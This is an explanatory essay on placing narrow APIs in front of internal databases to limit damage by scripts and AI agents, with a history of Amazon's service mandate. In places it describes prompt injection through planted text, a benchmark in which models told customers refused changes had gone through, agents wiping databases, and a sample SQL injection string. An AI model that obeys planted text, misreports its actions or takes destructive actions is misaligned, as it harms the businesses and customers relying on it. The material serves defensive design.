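# Putting APIs in front of internal databases to limit damage by software and AI agents, and Amazon's API mandate

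## Databases, APIs and unreliable callers

An application programming interface, or API, is a published set of operations that lets one program use another without direct access to its internals. Many organisations put an API in front of an internal database so that other programs in the organisation cannot read or change the stored data directly. Those programs must request one of the published operations, and the program behind the API checks each request before acting on it. Amazon ordered its software teams to work this way in about 2002, according to the only detailed recollection of the order. The practice has gained a second use since companies began connecting AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop and use tools, to the systems that hold their orders, accounts and customer records.

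### One refund, done two ways

A relational database stores records in tables, where each row is one record and each column holds one kind of fact about it. SQL is the general language that people and programs use to query and change these databases.

Take an online shop whose database has a table of 200,000 orders, one row each. The orders average $60, so customers have paid $12 million in all. One column holds the price paid. Another holds the amount refunded, which so far is zero in every row, and each night a payment program sends customers whatever new amounts it finds there. A customer now returns a $60 lamp from order 48213. An employee with direct access to the database can refund it with one SQL statement:

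```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = price WHERE id = 48213;
```

UPDATE names the table, SET gives the new value, and WHERE picks out the rows to change. Without the WHERE clause the statement is still valid SQL:

```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = price;
```

Every row now carries a full refund, and that night's payment run sends out $12 million. PostgreSQL's *Updating Data*, a page from the manual of a widely used database system, states that an UPDATE with no WHERE clause changes all the rows in the table. The manual presents this as an ordinary feature, with an example that raises the price of every product by 10 percent, so the employee should expect no error message. An UPDATE whose condition matches no row is not an error either, so an employee who types an order number that does not exist may believe that the refund went through.

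Databases can enforce some rules on their own. The shop could have its database reject any row in which the refund exceeds the price paid. A rule like this, which must stay true after every operation, is called an invariant. But the runaway UPDATE satisfies it in all 200,000 rows, because each customer gets back exactly what they paid. The damage comes from the number of rows, and SQL lets the caller set that number. The caller is whatever sends the request, whether a person's tool, a script, another program or an agent.

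For the second way of doing it, the shop puts a service in front of the table. A service is a program that owns some data and the rules for it, and other programs reach it only through its API. The employee's tool now sends this request:

```
refund_order(order = 48213, amount = 60)
```

The request carries a token, a secret string that proves to the API who is calling. The token's scope is the set of operations it permits. The service first checks that the scope includes refunds. It then fetches order 48213 and compares the requested amount with the price paid, less any earlier refund. If both checks pass, the service itself runs an UPDATE on the database, with a WHERE clause that a programmer wrote once and tested. If either fails, it changes nothing and returns the reason. A request without an order number gets an error, because the list has no operation for refunding every order.

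Although the employee is no more careful than before, a single call can now at worst refund one order that did not qualify, at an average cost of $60. A single SQL statement could do 200,000 times as much damage. But this limit applies only to each call, so a caller that works through every order number can still cost the shop $12 million. To prevent that, the shop also needs to limit how many refunds one caller can make in a given time.

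### Why a narrow interface limits harm

A caller can do only what the API offers, so the API's operations and checks determine the worst damage a caller can cause, provided that the checks are sound and there is no other way to reach the data. The service runs the same checks whatever the reason for a request, whether an employee mistyped a number, a script has a bug, or a fraudster talked a support clerk into a refund.

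Marc Brooker's *Agent Safety is a Box* applies this to AI agents. Brooker works at Amazon Web Services, which sells tools of the kind the essay recommends, but the reasoning does not depend on those products. Brooker argues that careful prompting and alignment help an agent succeed at its task but are not enough for safety, because the flexibility people want from agents also makes their behaviour hard to limit from the inside. The control therefore has to be outside the agent and deterministic, meaning that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. If a shop's control allows only one refund per order, capped at the purchase price, the shop can work out the most it could lose, whatever text an attacker gets the agent to read.

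Brooker's worked example is looser than that rule. It places a policy at a gateway, a checkpoint between callers and services that decides which requests pass, and the policy lets one named agent issue refunds under $500. A gateway that checks only the requested amount would pass a $499 refund on a $60 order. Limiting refunds to the purchase price requires checking the order itself, which the service that owns the orders is well placed to do.

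The underlying idea is half a century old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a "protected subsystem", a collection of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly and everyone else must call them at specified entry points. A service with an API is much the same thing on a larger scale. The paper also states the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason is that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so they were concerned with honest mistakes as well as attacks. In their airline example of the principle, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, but printing the full passenger list requires further authority, which the airline gives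 to the staff who handle boarding.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advise designers to list what callers may do rather than what they may not. If a needed operation is missing from a list of permissions, somebody soon notices because their work stops. A dangerous operation missing from a list of prohibitions may go unnoticed for years, because ordinary use never reveals it. An API is a list of permissions, whereas a database connection with a few forbidden commands relies on a list of prohibitions.

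Reports of damage by AI agents suggest how far harm can spread when nothing limits what a caller can reach. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents overwrote, deleted or leaked files. In 42 percent of them, the harm extended outside the project to system files, users' personal files or stored secrets. A collection of incidents cannot show how often agents go wrong, and these concern files rather than databases. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (November 2026) reports finding no earlier published study that compared database systems or their settings by the damage an agent's mistake causes.

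### How agents differ from other callers

Brooker defines an agent as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an operation that a developer makes available to the model, often a thin wrapper around an API call. The model writes a tool's name and input values. Ordinary software then makes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the loop repeats.

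The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In July 2026, the project's blog reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The sample request in that announcement names a tool called "search" and passes it one value, the word "otters". MCP standardises how such requests are sent but leaves the choice of operations to the shop, which could offer its `refund_order` operation or a tool called `run_sql` that accepts any statement.

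That choice matters more for agents than for older software, according to an essay of March 2026. Arpit Bhayani, in *Databases Were Not Designed For This*, argues that database design has rested for forty years on an unwritten contract about the caller. Developers wrote the application, reviewed its queries and tested them before release. From this contract Bhayani draws five assumptions:

- the caller runs deterministic code;
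- somebody intended every write;
- connections to the database are brief;
- bad queries fail loudly enough for a person to notice;
- only engineers need to understand the names of tables and columns.

Agents break all five, in Bhayani's account, and the first failure changes the case for an API the most. A bug in a conventional refund program is in code that someone can read, and a tester who finds the input that triggers it can trigger it again. An agent, however, composes its requests at run time. It may join five tables that no query has joined before, then send a quite different request because of the results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for security analysts, who have no fixed program to examine because the agent in effect writes many programs as it runs.

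This also makes least privilege harder to apply. An app developer can list in advance the permissions that the app needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website where programmers track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue, write in its comment box and do nothing else, but nobody could have known this before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and by then the agent has already read text from strangers. A short list of operations does not solve this problem, but it limits the damage that a badly chosen permission can do.

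Bhayani draws a different lesson from the same facts. He warns that safeguards in application code do not constrain agents the way they constrain conventional software, and he recommends limits inside the database, such as a separate account with minimal rights for each type of agent. The warning is sound for an agent with its own database connection, which can write queries that bypass the application's checks, but an agent that can reach only the refund service has no such connection.

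Agents also misread their tasks. In an example from Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Data Environments*, a user asks how many sales activities each account has. An agent that relies only on table names may count the rows of ActivityHistory, which logs changes, instead of those of Task and Event, which hold the activities, and so give the user a wrong number. The same kind of confusion does more damage when the agent can write to the database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

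Other errors go unnoticed when they happen. Bhayani describes an agent that queried an older system and received a successful response with no data, because a fault further down had gone unreported. The agent treated the missing data as a sign that nothing was wrong and processed 500 transactions on incomplete information, each with an approval in the log. Bhayani calls the case documented but names no company. A refund service would have caught part of such a failure because it looks up the price itself instead of relying on the caller's information.

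Speed makes each of these errors larger. People pause between requests to read and think, and flashdba's *AI Agents Don't Just Add Load. They Change Its Shape* (2026) points out that these pauses have always limited the load on databases, although nobody designed them to. Agents don't pause like this. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026) recorded an average of 12.7 SQL queries per attempt when an OpenAI model from 2025 worked on questions that spanned two databases. Many of these queries were to find out what the tables contained. Liu and colleagues estimate that a single agent could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second. A coding agent wiped one company's database in nine seconds, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026), and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports a developer's allegation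 that works out at about 466 files a second. At that rate, a caller could send a refund request for every order in the shop in a little over seven minutes.

Finally, an attacker can mislead an agent through prompt injection, which means planting text in what a model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. He doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, because database software can keep instructions and data apart, whereas a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. He therefore tells designers to assume that an attacker can do whatever the agent's tools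 can do, and to work mainly on fixed limits for those tools. If the agent has `run_sql`, the attacker can do anything its database account permits, which may affect the whole table of orders. If it has `refund_order`, the attacker can obtain refunds that the shop does not owe, each no larger than the price of an order.

Planted text can mislead an agent without containing a command. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a task where the agent must summarise a support ticket in which the customer has written that the company already approved a 20 percent credit. A model that repeats this as fact has been misled by the planted text. Across 19 current models and 2,337 runs on 41 tasks, models followed planted text in 266 runs, about one in nine, and every model did so at least once. The benchmark puts a gateway between the agent and the company's systems,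 and it also exposes a kind of harm that checks on operations do not catch. Typically, the gateway refused a change and the model then told the customer or a colleague that the change had gone through.

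## What Amazon ordered around 2002, and why

Amazon gave its order two decades before companies began connecting AI agents to their systems, and the idea behind it was already several years old. In May 1998, a group of the company's senior engineers wrote *The Distributed Computing Manifesto*, a proposal for rebuilding the software behind the online shop. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, published the full text on his blog, All Things Distributed, in 2022.

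### The proposal of 1998

The engineers wanted Amazon to be able to process ten times as many orders as it then did. A large program called Obidos produced the website's pages, and it and many smaller programs worked directly on shared databases. Every program therefore had the data model (the names of the tables and columns and the relations between them) written into it. Whenever somebody changed the model, programmers had to change the applications too, even if what the applications did was to stay the same. The engineers also complained of a "proliferation of Perl scripts", small improvised programs that by then largely ran the business.

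The shop with 200,000 orders could have the same trouble. Suppose its order team wants to record several partial refunds for one order, so it moves refunds from the orders table into their own table. The nightly payment program still queries the old column and fails, as does every script that uses that column. If all these programs called a service instead of querying the table, the team would only have to rewrite the SQL inside the service, and requests such as `refund_order` would work as before.

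The manifesto proposed this second arrangement. Applications would lose direct access to the database and instead go through an interface that contained the business logic for each function. The engineers planned to phase out direct access gradually because staff relied on the data. They warned that Amazon's developers had never had to design an interface that hides the data model, and they left the choice of technology for later.

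They also acknowledged a drawback to another part of the plan. Orders would move from one processing step to the next, carrying the data each step needs, instead of staying in one central database. With a central database, a customer whose credit card has expired can supply a new number, and every program has it immediately. Under the plan, the new number would have to reach whichever step was holding the order.

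More than a year later, much of this work was still to do. Ben Slivka, who had led the team behind version 3 of Microsoft's web browser, joined Amazon in September 1999 and interviewed 45 people there. In a memo that October, which he later published as *Amazon.com Key Challenges*, he reported that more than 100 of Amazon's roughly 250 software engineers worked on Obidos. Because Obidos was a single executable file, a change by any of them could affect all the others' work. Slivka wrote that the department's leaders agreed they had to split it into components but had not decided where to begin.

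### The order as Steve Yegge recalled it

The only detailed recollection of the order comes from Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon from late 1998 to mid-2005 and then moved to Google. In October 2011, he wrote a long post urging his Google colleagues to build platforms as Amazon had. He made it public by accident, as he explained a week later in *The one after platforms where Steve Yegge shares Amazon war stories*.

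In the original post, *Stevey's Google Platforms Rant*, Yegge writes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and then its chief executive, issued the mandate "back around 2002 I think, plus or minus a year". He introduces its contents with the words "something along these lines", so what follows is a paraphrase of a paraphrase:

1. Every team must offer its data and functions through service interfaces.
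2. Teams must communicate with each other through those interfaces.
3. Programs may communicate in no other way. A team may not link another team's code into its own program, read another team's data store, share memory with another team's program or use any back door.
4. Teams may use whatever technology they like.
5. Teams must design every interface so that Amazon could open it to outside developers, without exception.
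6. Anyone who does not comply will lose their job.
7. Thank you, and have a nice day.

Yegge writes that he added the seventh point as a joke, but that the sixth was real. He says Bezos put the chief information officer, Rick Dalzell, in charge of making sure teams obeyed.

Retellings often present these points as the text of a memo. Nordic APIs' *The Bezos API Mandate*, a trade article, calls the story "tech legend" but discusses it assuming the memo existed in the form usually shared. Its version of the memo keeps Yegge's joke but omits his aside that Bezos doesn't care which technology the teams use.

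No copy of such a memo is public, and there may never have been one. In The Pragmatic Engineer's podcast interview *Amazon, Google and Vibe Coding with Steve Yegge* (2025), Yegge said that everybody believes there was a real memo but that Bezos would not have written one: "He just tells people stuff, and it happens." The lack of a document proves little, because Amazon has kept poor records. When GeekWire (2026) prepared a history of Amazon's cloud business, the company could not find even the six-page founding plan from September 2003.

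The date is only as reliable as Yegge's memory. Searches for an Amazon API order from 2016 turn up only accounts of the earlier one, such as one on the blog API Evangelist, which also dates the order to around 2002.

Other evidence fits Yegge's account without confirming that Bezos gave the order. Vogels told a German conference in 2008 that Amazon moved to services between 2001 and 2004, according to a listener's notes, INNOQ's *Notes from Werner Vogels's Keynote*. Yegge remembers Dalzell constantly using the term "hardened interface". Vogels used the same term in an ACM Queue interview, *Discipline and Focus*, and said that Amazon allowed no direct database access anywhere. Allan Vermeulen, an engineering leader who joined Amazon in 1999, told CloudZero that people there were discussing hardened APIs before he arrived. The rule was therefore not new in 2002, but according to Yegge, Bezos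 made it compulsory for every team.

### The reasons on record

Vogels gave a full account of the reasons in *A Conversation with Werner Vogels*, a 2006 ACM Queue interview by the database researcher Jim Gray. Vogels said that Amazon had concentrated for years on making its databases hold more items, customers and orders. In 2001, it became clear that Obidos could not grow any further either. When Gray asked whether the limit was performance or manageability, Vogels mostly described problems of manageability. He said the system combined so many complex pieces that it could no longer evolve. Parts that needed to grow separately were competing for resources with code that their developers did not know, and nobody clearly owned anything. The databases had the same problem, because many teams and processes shared them.

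Amazon therefore enclosed each set of data with the business logic that works on it and made a published interface the only way in. Services did not share data with each other. In Vogels's account, this let a service's owners reorganise their storage, or make it faster and more reliable, without involving its callers. Each team also ran the service it had built and was responsible for its faults, as there was no separate operations department. The *Discipline and Focus* interview adds that, in return, a team could pick its own tools and design methods as long as the rest of the company used its work through the API. This matches Yegge's fourth point.

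Vermeulen describes the same problem from the developers' side. He calls a database that several teams share "an absolute disaster", and gives the example of a team that changes a table to mark which customers have a gift card, which breaks the software of every other team that uses the table. If a team adding clothing features and a team adding electronics features both need to alter the same database, one has to wait for the other. When Amazon's leaders looked at why so much work depended on talking to other teams, they decided to remove the need for that communication rather than improve it, by having teams work through well-defined interfaces.

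Yegge gives a different motive in his 2011 post. He argues that Bezos wanted Amazon to be a platform that other companies could build on, which would explain the fifth point. This ambition predated the order. According to Slivka's memo, Joe Galli, a senior executive, predicted in August 1999 that when Amazon's revenue reached $200 billion, half would come from its stores and half from platform services.

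In 2025, however, Yegge tentatively gave another explanation. He had worked on software for Amazon's customer service staff, and Bezos met with that group every week to review the ten most common reasons customers got in touch. The group complained that it could not fix the causes because they were in code owned by the website, supply chain and warehouse teams. Its programmers had to link against that code and try to make it run on their own machines. In this account, Bezos promised to deal with anyone who stood in the way. The two explanations are compatible, since Bezos could have had more than one reason, but Yegge said he had never thought about the second one before.

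None of these accounts gives protection against careless or hostile callers as the purpose. The third point in Yegge's version also suggests a different concern, because it expressly forbids teams to read each other's data stores, and a rule meant mainly to prevent damage would have started with writes. A program that only reads a table cannot corrupt it, but it depends on the table's structure and will fail when the owner changes that structure.

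Vermeulen does mention one kind of harm. Developers sometimes changed a line of code without knowing who relied on it, and the website went down when Amazon deployed the new version. Separating the teams' software helps prevent such harm from code changes, but the refund example involves a bad request to a program that works properly.

Bezos came closest to giving a safety reason several years later, in his letter to shareholders for 2010, which Vogels reprinted in All Things Distributed's *The Amazon.com 2010 Shareholder Letter Focusses on Technology* (2011). Bezos wrote that Amazon's services enclose their data and can be used only through hardened interfaces, and that this "reduces side effects". In the same sentence he gave the familiar reason, that each service can then develop at its own pace without affecting the rest. People who now cite the mandate as a safety measure are therefore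 describing an effect it helped to bring about, and they have little evidence that anyone intended it.

### Colleagues as a source of harm

Yegge writes that once the order took effect, every other team at Amazon became a potential denial-of-service attacker, able to flood a service with requests until it couldn't serve anyone. He adds that nobody could make real progress until every service had serious quotas, which cap the number of requests a caller may make, and throttling, which slows down or refuses requests above a set rate.

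Colleagues can overload a service by accident. Suppose one team's page lists 25 products, and a programmer writes it to request each price separately instead of all of them together. The price service then receives 25 times as many requests as it should, from code its owners have never seen. Request quotas protected the capacity of Amazon's services. In the refund shop, they would also limit how much money a faulty caller could pay out.

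Yegge writes that working through services taught Amazon's teams not to trust each other in most of the ways they already weren't supposed to trust outside developers. A buggy script sends a service the same requests whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent running inside a company, since being on the internal network does not make its requests more reliable.

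In *Discipline and Focus*, Vogels also advised architects to design as if components were failing all the time. He counted humans as components, along with hardware and software, but his concern was keeping the site available.

The points that Yegge lists close the routes around a service, but they do not require a team to check requests, identify callers or keep the set of operations small. A team could have complied with an API whose single operation ran any SQL statement it received. That would have defeated the purpose of hiding the data model and left the shop exposed to the same $12 million mistake. The manifesto had gone further and called for the service to enforce the business rules for its data. The fifth point also pushed teams towards stricter interfaces, since a team that may one day open its API to strangers has to consider what they could do with it.

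### What the services cost

Yegge's post also describes the policy's disadvantages, which he had no reason to exaggerate because he approved of the policy. Finding the cause of a fault became much harder. A problem report might pass through 20 services before it reached the team responsible, which would take five hours if each team took 15 minutes to respond. To shorten this delay, Amazon had to build additional software for measurement and reporting.

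Monitoring became harder as well. A service can pass a routine health check even when the part that answers health checks is the only part still working. To learn whether a service works, its owners have to send it real requests and check the answers, then do the same for the services it depends on. Yegge concludes that monitoring on this scale is indistinguishable from automated testing. According to INNOQ's notes, Vogels gave a similar example in his 2008 talk of a machine that returned only errors, but so quickly that the software distributing requests kept sending it more.

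With hundreds of services, developers also needed a way to find them. Amazon built a registry service where programs can look up every other service, its operations, its location and whether it is running. Yegge writes that debugging another team's code became nearly impossible without a standard way to run any service in an isolated test environment.

In 2006, Vogels named testing as one of his biggest headaches. He asked how anyone could test an email to a customer about a pair of jeans that was out of stock and would be back in two days, and said Amazon had no simple answers. Services were not the only cause, since Slivka had called himself "most appalled" by Amazon's testing in 1999, when Obidos was still a single program.

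Vermeulen recalls accepting that giving each team its own database would also mean some waste and more licence fees to Oracle, the supplier. Separate teams also found it hard to make changes that affected all of them. In a conversation with Tom Killalea, who joined Amazon in 1998, Vogels described what happened when the company began selling digital goods. The ordering software required a postal address for delivery. The digital group asked the 80 or so teams that dealt with orders to change this, and the teams replied that they had not budgeted for it. Amazon let the digital group build its own ordering system instead. That was quicker, but a company with two ordering systems has to get every rule about orders right in both.

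Old interfaces were another burden. Vogels told Killalea that people sometimes read about an outdated API on the internal wiki and start "hammering your service" through it, although its owners thought they had retired it. (Fortune (2026) reports that in 2026 Amazon blamed one incident on an engineer who had followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent drew from an old wiki page.) An anonymous commenter on GeekWire's 2011 news report *Classic rant by Google engineer rips apart Google +*, who claimed to have spent five years at Amazon, made the related complaint that the load and the features kept growing but teams could never withdraw an old interface. Nobody can verify the comment, though it agrees with what Vogels says.

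Most of this extra work grows with the number of services. In his letter for 2010, Bezos wrote that Amazon's software called between 200 and 300 services to build one product page. A shop that puts one service in front of its orders table has to monitor and maintain that service, but it does not need a registry to find it, and fault reports go to only one team.

### Whether the order produced Amazon Web Services

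Amazon Web Services, or AWS, rents computing power and storage to other organisations and brings in nearly $129 billion a year, according to GeekWire. The dates support the claim that Bezos's order helped prepare Amazon for this business. That is a weaker claim than the popular account, in which Bezos made every team build interfaces fit for outsiders and Amazon created its cloud business by opening them. Yegge's post encourages the popular account by presenting AWS as the result of Bezos's realisation that the systems for selling and shipping books could serve as a general computing platform.

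Amazon's first public web services, released in July 2002, fit the popular version best. They let outside developers search the product catalogue and build applications on it. But Robert Frederick's team, which supplied the technical groundwork, had been building internal web services since 1999, before the earliest date in Yegge's estimate. Frederick also recalls that when a colleague proposed opening the catalogue in 2002, nearly all the senior leaders in the room said no, some because they feared educating competitors, and that Bezos overruled them. If the order already existed, most of those leaders had not understood it as a plan to sell access.

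The business of renting out computers and storage has a separate origin, in the summer of 2003. Bezos had asked Andy Jassy, then his technical adviser and later the head of AWS, to find out why software projects took so long. Jassy found that engineers were spending months building storage, databases and computing capacity from scratch for each project. He and a few colleagues reasoned that other companies must have the same problem. According to Fortune (2015), Jassy's plan won approval in October 2003 with support from Dalzell, who argued that Amazon would be investing in such resources for itself anyway. Dalzell had also enforced the order, which connects the two, but the order had not fixed the shortage of common building blocks that Jassy found. Vermeulen, who ran the first AWS engineering team, also traces the idea to this repeated work, which he blames on the tangled state of the old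 software.

The individual AWS products had different origins. Bezos wrote in his 2010 letter that three AWS storage products, including the Simple Storage Service (S3), took their basic architecture from technology Amazon had developed for itself. Vogels told Killalea that S3 came out of a review of Amazon's storage after a "mishap" with a database supplier in December 2004. But an engineer who joined in January 2004 told GeekWire that on his first day his manager handed him the plan for S3, which Bezos had already approved, so the review may have shaped S3 but cannot have started it. The other founding product, the Elastic Compute Cloud, rents out computers by the hour. A small team in Cape Town built it largely on its own, after an Amazon vice president who wanted to move back to South Africa got permission to open an office there.

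## Fixed operations and checks on each request

Amazon's cloud business now sells customer-service agents that process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). If the shop with 200,000 orders connected such an agent to its `refund_order` operation, the agent would supply an order number and an amount, and code that the agent cannot change would handle the request. The shop's protection depends on what that code does with the two values.

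### One request, step by step

The request arrives as text. The service parses the text into named fields and rejects the request if a field is missing or unfamiliar. It then checks types and ranges. The order must be a whole number, and the amount must be a sum of money greater than zero. Without that lower limit, a caller could request a refund of minus $60 on the $60 lamp. That is less than the price, so the later comparison would pass and the refunded column would fall to −60. A second request, for $120, would then pass too, because the price minus the refunds so far would be $120.

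Next, the service uses the token to identify the caller and check that its scope includes refunds. If the agent talks to customers directly, the service should also check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation. It should take the customer's identity from the token, because if the agent supplies the customer's name, anyone who can mislead the agent can claim a stranger's refund. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*, the weakness that lets callers reach other people's records by changing an identifier rose from 30th place to 24th.

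Only now does the service turn to the orders table:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT price, refunded FROM orders WHERE id = $1 FOR UPDATE;
-- the service's own code tests the business rule here
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + $2 WHERE id = $1;
COMMIT;
```

BEGIN and COMMIT enclose a transaction, a group of statements that the database carries out completely or not at all. The SELECT reads the order. The service then checks the business rule that the amount must not exceed the price less any earlier refund, and cancels the transaction if it does. The words FOR UPDATE lock the row until the transaction ends. Without the lock, two requests for the same lamp could arrive together, and the service could approve both because it read each time that the shop had refunded nothing. The lock makes the second request wait until the first transaction ends, so the service reads that the shop has already refunded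 $60 and rejects the second request.

The symbols `$1` and `$2` are placeholders. The service sends the database the statement with the placeholders in it and sends the order number and amount separately, so nothing in those values can alter the statement's structure. Programmers call this a parameterised query. The careless alternative is to paste the caller's text into the statement. If the service did that and had also skipped the type check, a caller could send `48213 OR true` as the order number, and the database would receive this:

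```sql
UPDATE orders SET refunded = refunded + 60 WHERE id = 48213 OR true;
```

The condition is true of every row, so an operation meant for one order refunds $60 on all 200,000, again totaling $12 million. This is SQL injection, in which the database runs text that a caller supplied as data as if it were code. MITRE ranks it second in its 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. The type check would have stopped this example, but wouldn't help with a field such as a customer's name, which may contain almost any text.

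After the transaction, the service logs the caller, order, amount and outcome before it replies. It also logs refusals, since a run of them may be the first sign of a faulty caller.

Suppose an agent requests a $20 partial refund and the service pays it, but the reply gets lost. If the agent tries again, the customer gets $40, even though both requests are within the rules. The usual remedy is for the caller to give each request a unique number and reuse that number when retrying. The service can then recognise the repeat and return the first result instead of paying twice.

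### Why the rule holds for any caller

The shop wants the refund in every row of its table to stay at least zero and at most the price. This invariant always holds if the table satisfies it when the service starts and every operation preserves it. An operation preserves the invariant if a table that satisfies it before a call still satisfies it afterwards, whatever values the caller sends.

The proof is by induction on the number of calls. The invariant holds after zero calls, by the first condition. Suppose it holds after *n* calls. The next call starts from a table that satisfies the invariant, so by the second condition the table still satisfies it after that call. The invariant therefore holds after any number of calls, in any order.

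It remains to show that `refund_order` meets the second condition. If the service refuses the request, the table does not change. If it accepts, the checks have established that

0 < amount ≤ price − refunded

and adding the old refund to each part gives

refunded < refunded + amount ≤ price.

The old refund was at least zero, so the new one is between zero and the price. No other row changes, because each order number belongs to exactly one row.

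This argument holds no matter who sends a request or why, which is the main theoretical reason to use fixed operations for agents.

The argument depends on the code, on the service being the only way to reach the database, and on calls for the same order taking effect one after another, which the row lock ensures. It also has to cover every operation on the list, including those that programmers add later. Suppose the shop adds `change_price` for correcting mistakes. If it lets a caller lower the lamp's price to $40 after a $60 refund, the invariant fails, although nobody has changed `refund_order`. An operation such as `run_sql` makes the proof impossible, because some of the statements it accepts break the invariant. A database constraint with the same rule is a useful second defence, since it would reject both the faulty price change and a refund that a bug in the service let through.

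### Information hiding and well-formed transactions

Software designers first argued for this arrangement because it made programs easier to change. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that indexes lines of text. In the conventional design, each processing step was a module that worked directly on the stored lines, so storing the characters differently meant changing every module. In the other design, a single module held the lines, and the rest had to call it to get a character or count the words, so the same change affected only that module.

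Parnas called the second approach "information hiding" and recommended putting a data structure in one module together with the procedures that read and modify it. He argued that this would make systems easier to change and understand, and would let separate groups work independently. Amazon's engineers gave similar reasons decades later. Parnas did not present information hiding as a security measure, but his storage module restricted how other modules could call it, and a call that broke a restriction went to an error-handling routine. Because all changes to the data must go through such a module, it is a natural place for checks.

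Protecting data became the purpose of fixed operations in April 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper on commercial security. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they suggested that earlier research had favoured the confidentiality needed by the defence establishment at the expense of the integrity needed by businesses. They based their alternative on well-formed transactions, separation of duties and an audit trail. Interest in the paper led to a three-day workshop on the subject that October.

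A well-formed transaction is a procedure that changes data only in ways that keep it valid. Clark and Wilson based the idea on double-entry bookkeeping, where a clerk records every movement of money in two accounts so that the books still balance. Like the refund proof, their argument starts with a check that the data is valid and then relies on approved procedures to keep it valid. Separation of duties is the further rule that whoever writes or approves a procedure should not also use it. In the shop, an agent with access to `refund_order` should therefore have no way to edit the service's code. This is a practical concern where companies also use agents as programmers.

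### What an invariant still permits

A faulty agent can refund every order in full, one call at a time, without breaking the invariant, so the shop can still lose $12 million. Brooker's stricter rule of one refund per order permits the same loss. The rule does limit what the shop can lose, but only to the total value of everything it has ever sold.

A stricter invariant lowers the limit. Suppose warehouse staff record each returned parcel, and `refund_order` rejects any order without such a record. If customers have returned 8,000 orders of average price, a faulty agent can refund at most $480,000, and only to people who sent something back. But the rule depends on reliable records. If the agent can also call an operation that records returns, it can create the missing records itself, and the limit is $12 million again.

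Such a rule is harder to enforce across separate services. If the warehouse keeps its returns in its own database, as it would under Amazon's arrangement, a single transaction in the orders database cannot cover both orders and returns. The refund service has to query the warehouse's service, and a clerk might correct a mistaken entry after the response but before the refund is issued. The induction works for each service's own data but does not automatically extend to a rule that spans two services.

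Some conditions cannot be checked against a database. If the shop refunds lamps that arrived broken without asking customers to return them, no column can establish whether a customer told the truth. For those refunds, the shop has to rely on other measures, such as limits on the number of calls. Invariants also do not restrict what an operation reads. An operation that returned every customer's address would leave the table unchanged, so it would preserve every invariant the shop could write.

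### What a gateway can and cannot check

Brooker's example policy uses Cedar, a language for access rules, to set a $500 limit on one agent's refunds. This limit belongs in the gateway, separate from these checks, because it depends only on the request and the caller's identity and can be applied without looking at an order.

The gateway is a good place for rules that depend on who is calling. Suppose a customer returns a $2,000 sofa. The refund service would allow a full refund because it equals the price, but the gateway blocks it because it exceeds this agent's limit, and an employee with more authority has to handle it. The shop can also lower one agent's limit without changing the refund service.

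The agent could still get round the limit by requesting five refunds of $400. Brooker's condition checks one amount at a time, so each request passes the gateway. Each also passes the service, because the total refunded never exceeds the price. The rule of one refund per order would stop the second request, but the service would have to enforce it because the gateway has no record of earlier refunds.

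Rules about stored data belong in the service, inside the transaction that makes the change. If the shop had the gateway look up the order before deciding, the problem of two requests arriving together would return, because another refund could go through after the gateway's check but before the service locked the row. The gateway would also depend on the layout of the orders table, which the API is meant to hide.

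Google uses a similar checkpoint for its own staff. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety*, an article in *Communications of the ACM* about the company's methods, describes "safe proxies" between engineers and the systems that run Google's live services. These proxies can check whether a requested action is safe, require a second person's authorisation and slow down potentially destructive actions. Google uses them partly to guard against honest mistakes, malicious insiders and attackers who have taken over an engineer's account. Since Google does not rely on its trained engineers to be careful, it is hard to argue that a language model needs less supervision.

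Brooker adds in a footnote that developers must build the tools so that callers cannot use them for unexpected purposes. He thinks the makers of cloud software have already done much of this work, because they assume that clients may be hostile. A shop cannot assume that this work has been done for an internal service that one team wrote for colleagues it trusted.

### Missing rules and over-general operations

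A service enforces only the rules its developers wrote, and they can miss some. MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses ranks missing authorization, where a program fails to check whether a caller is allowed to do what it requests, fourth, up from ninth the year before.

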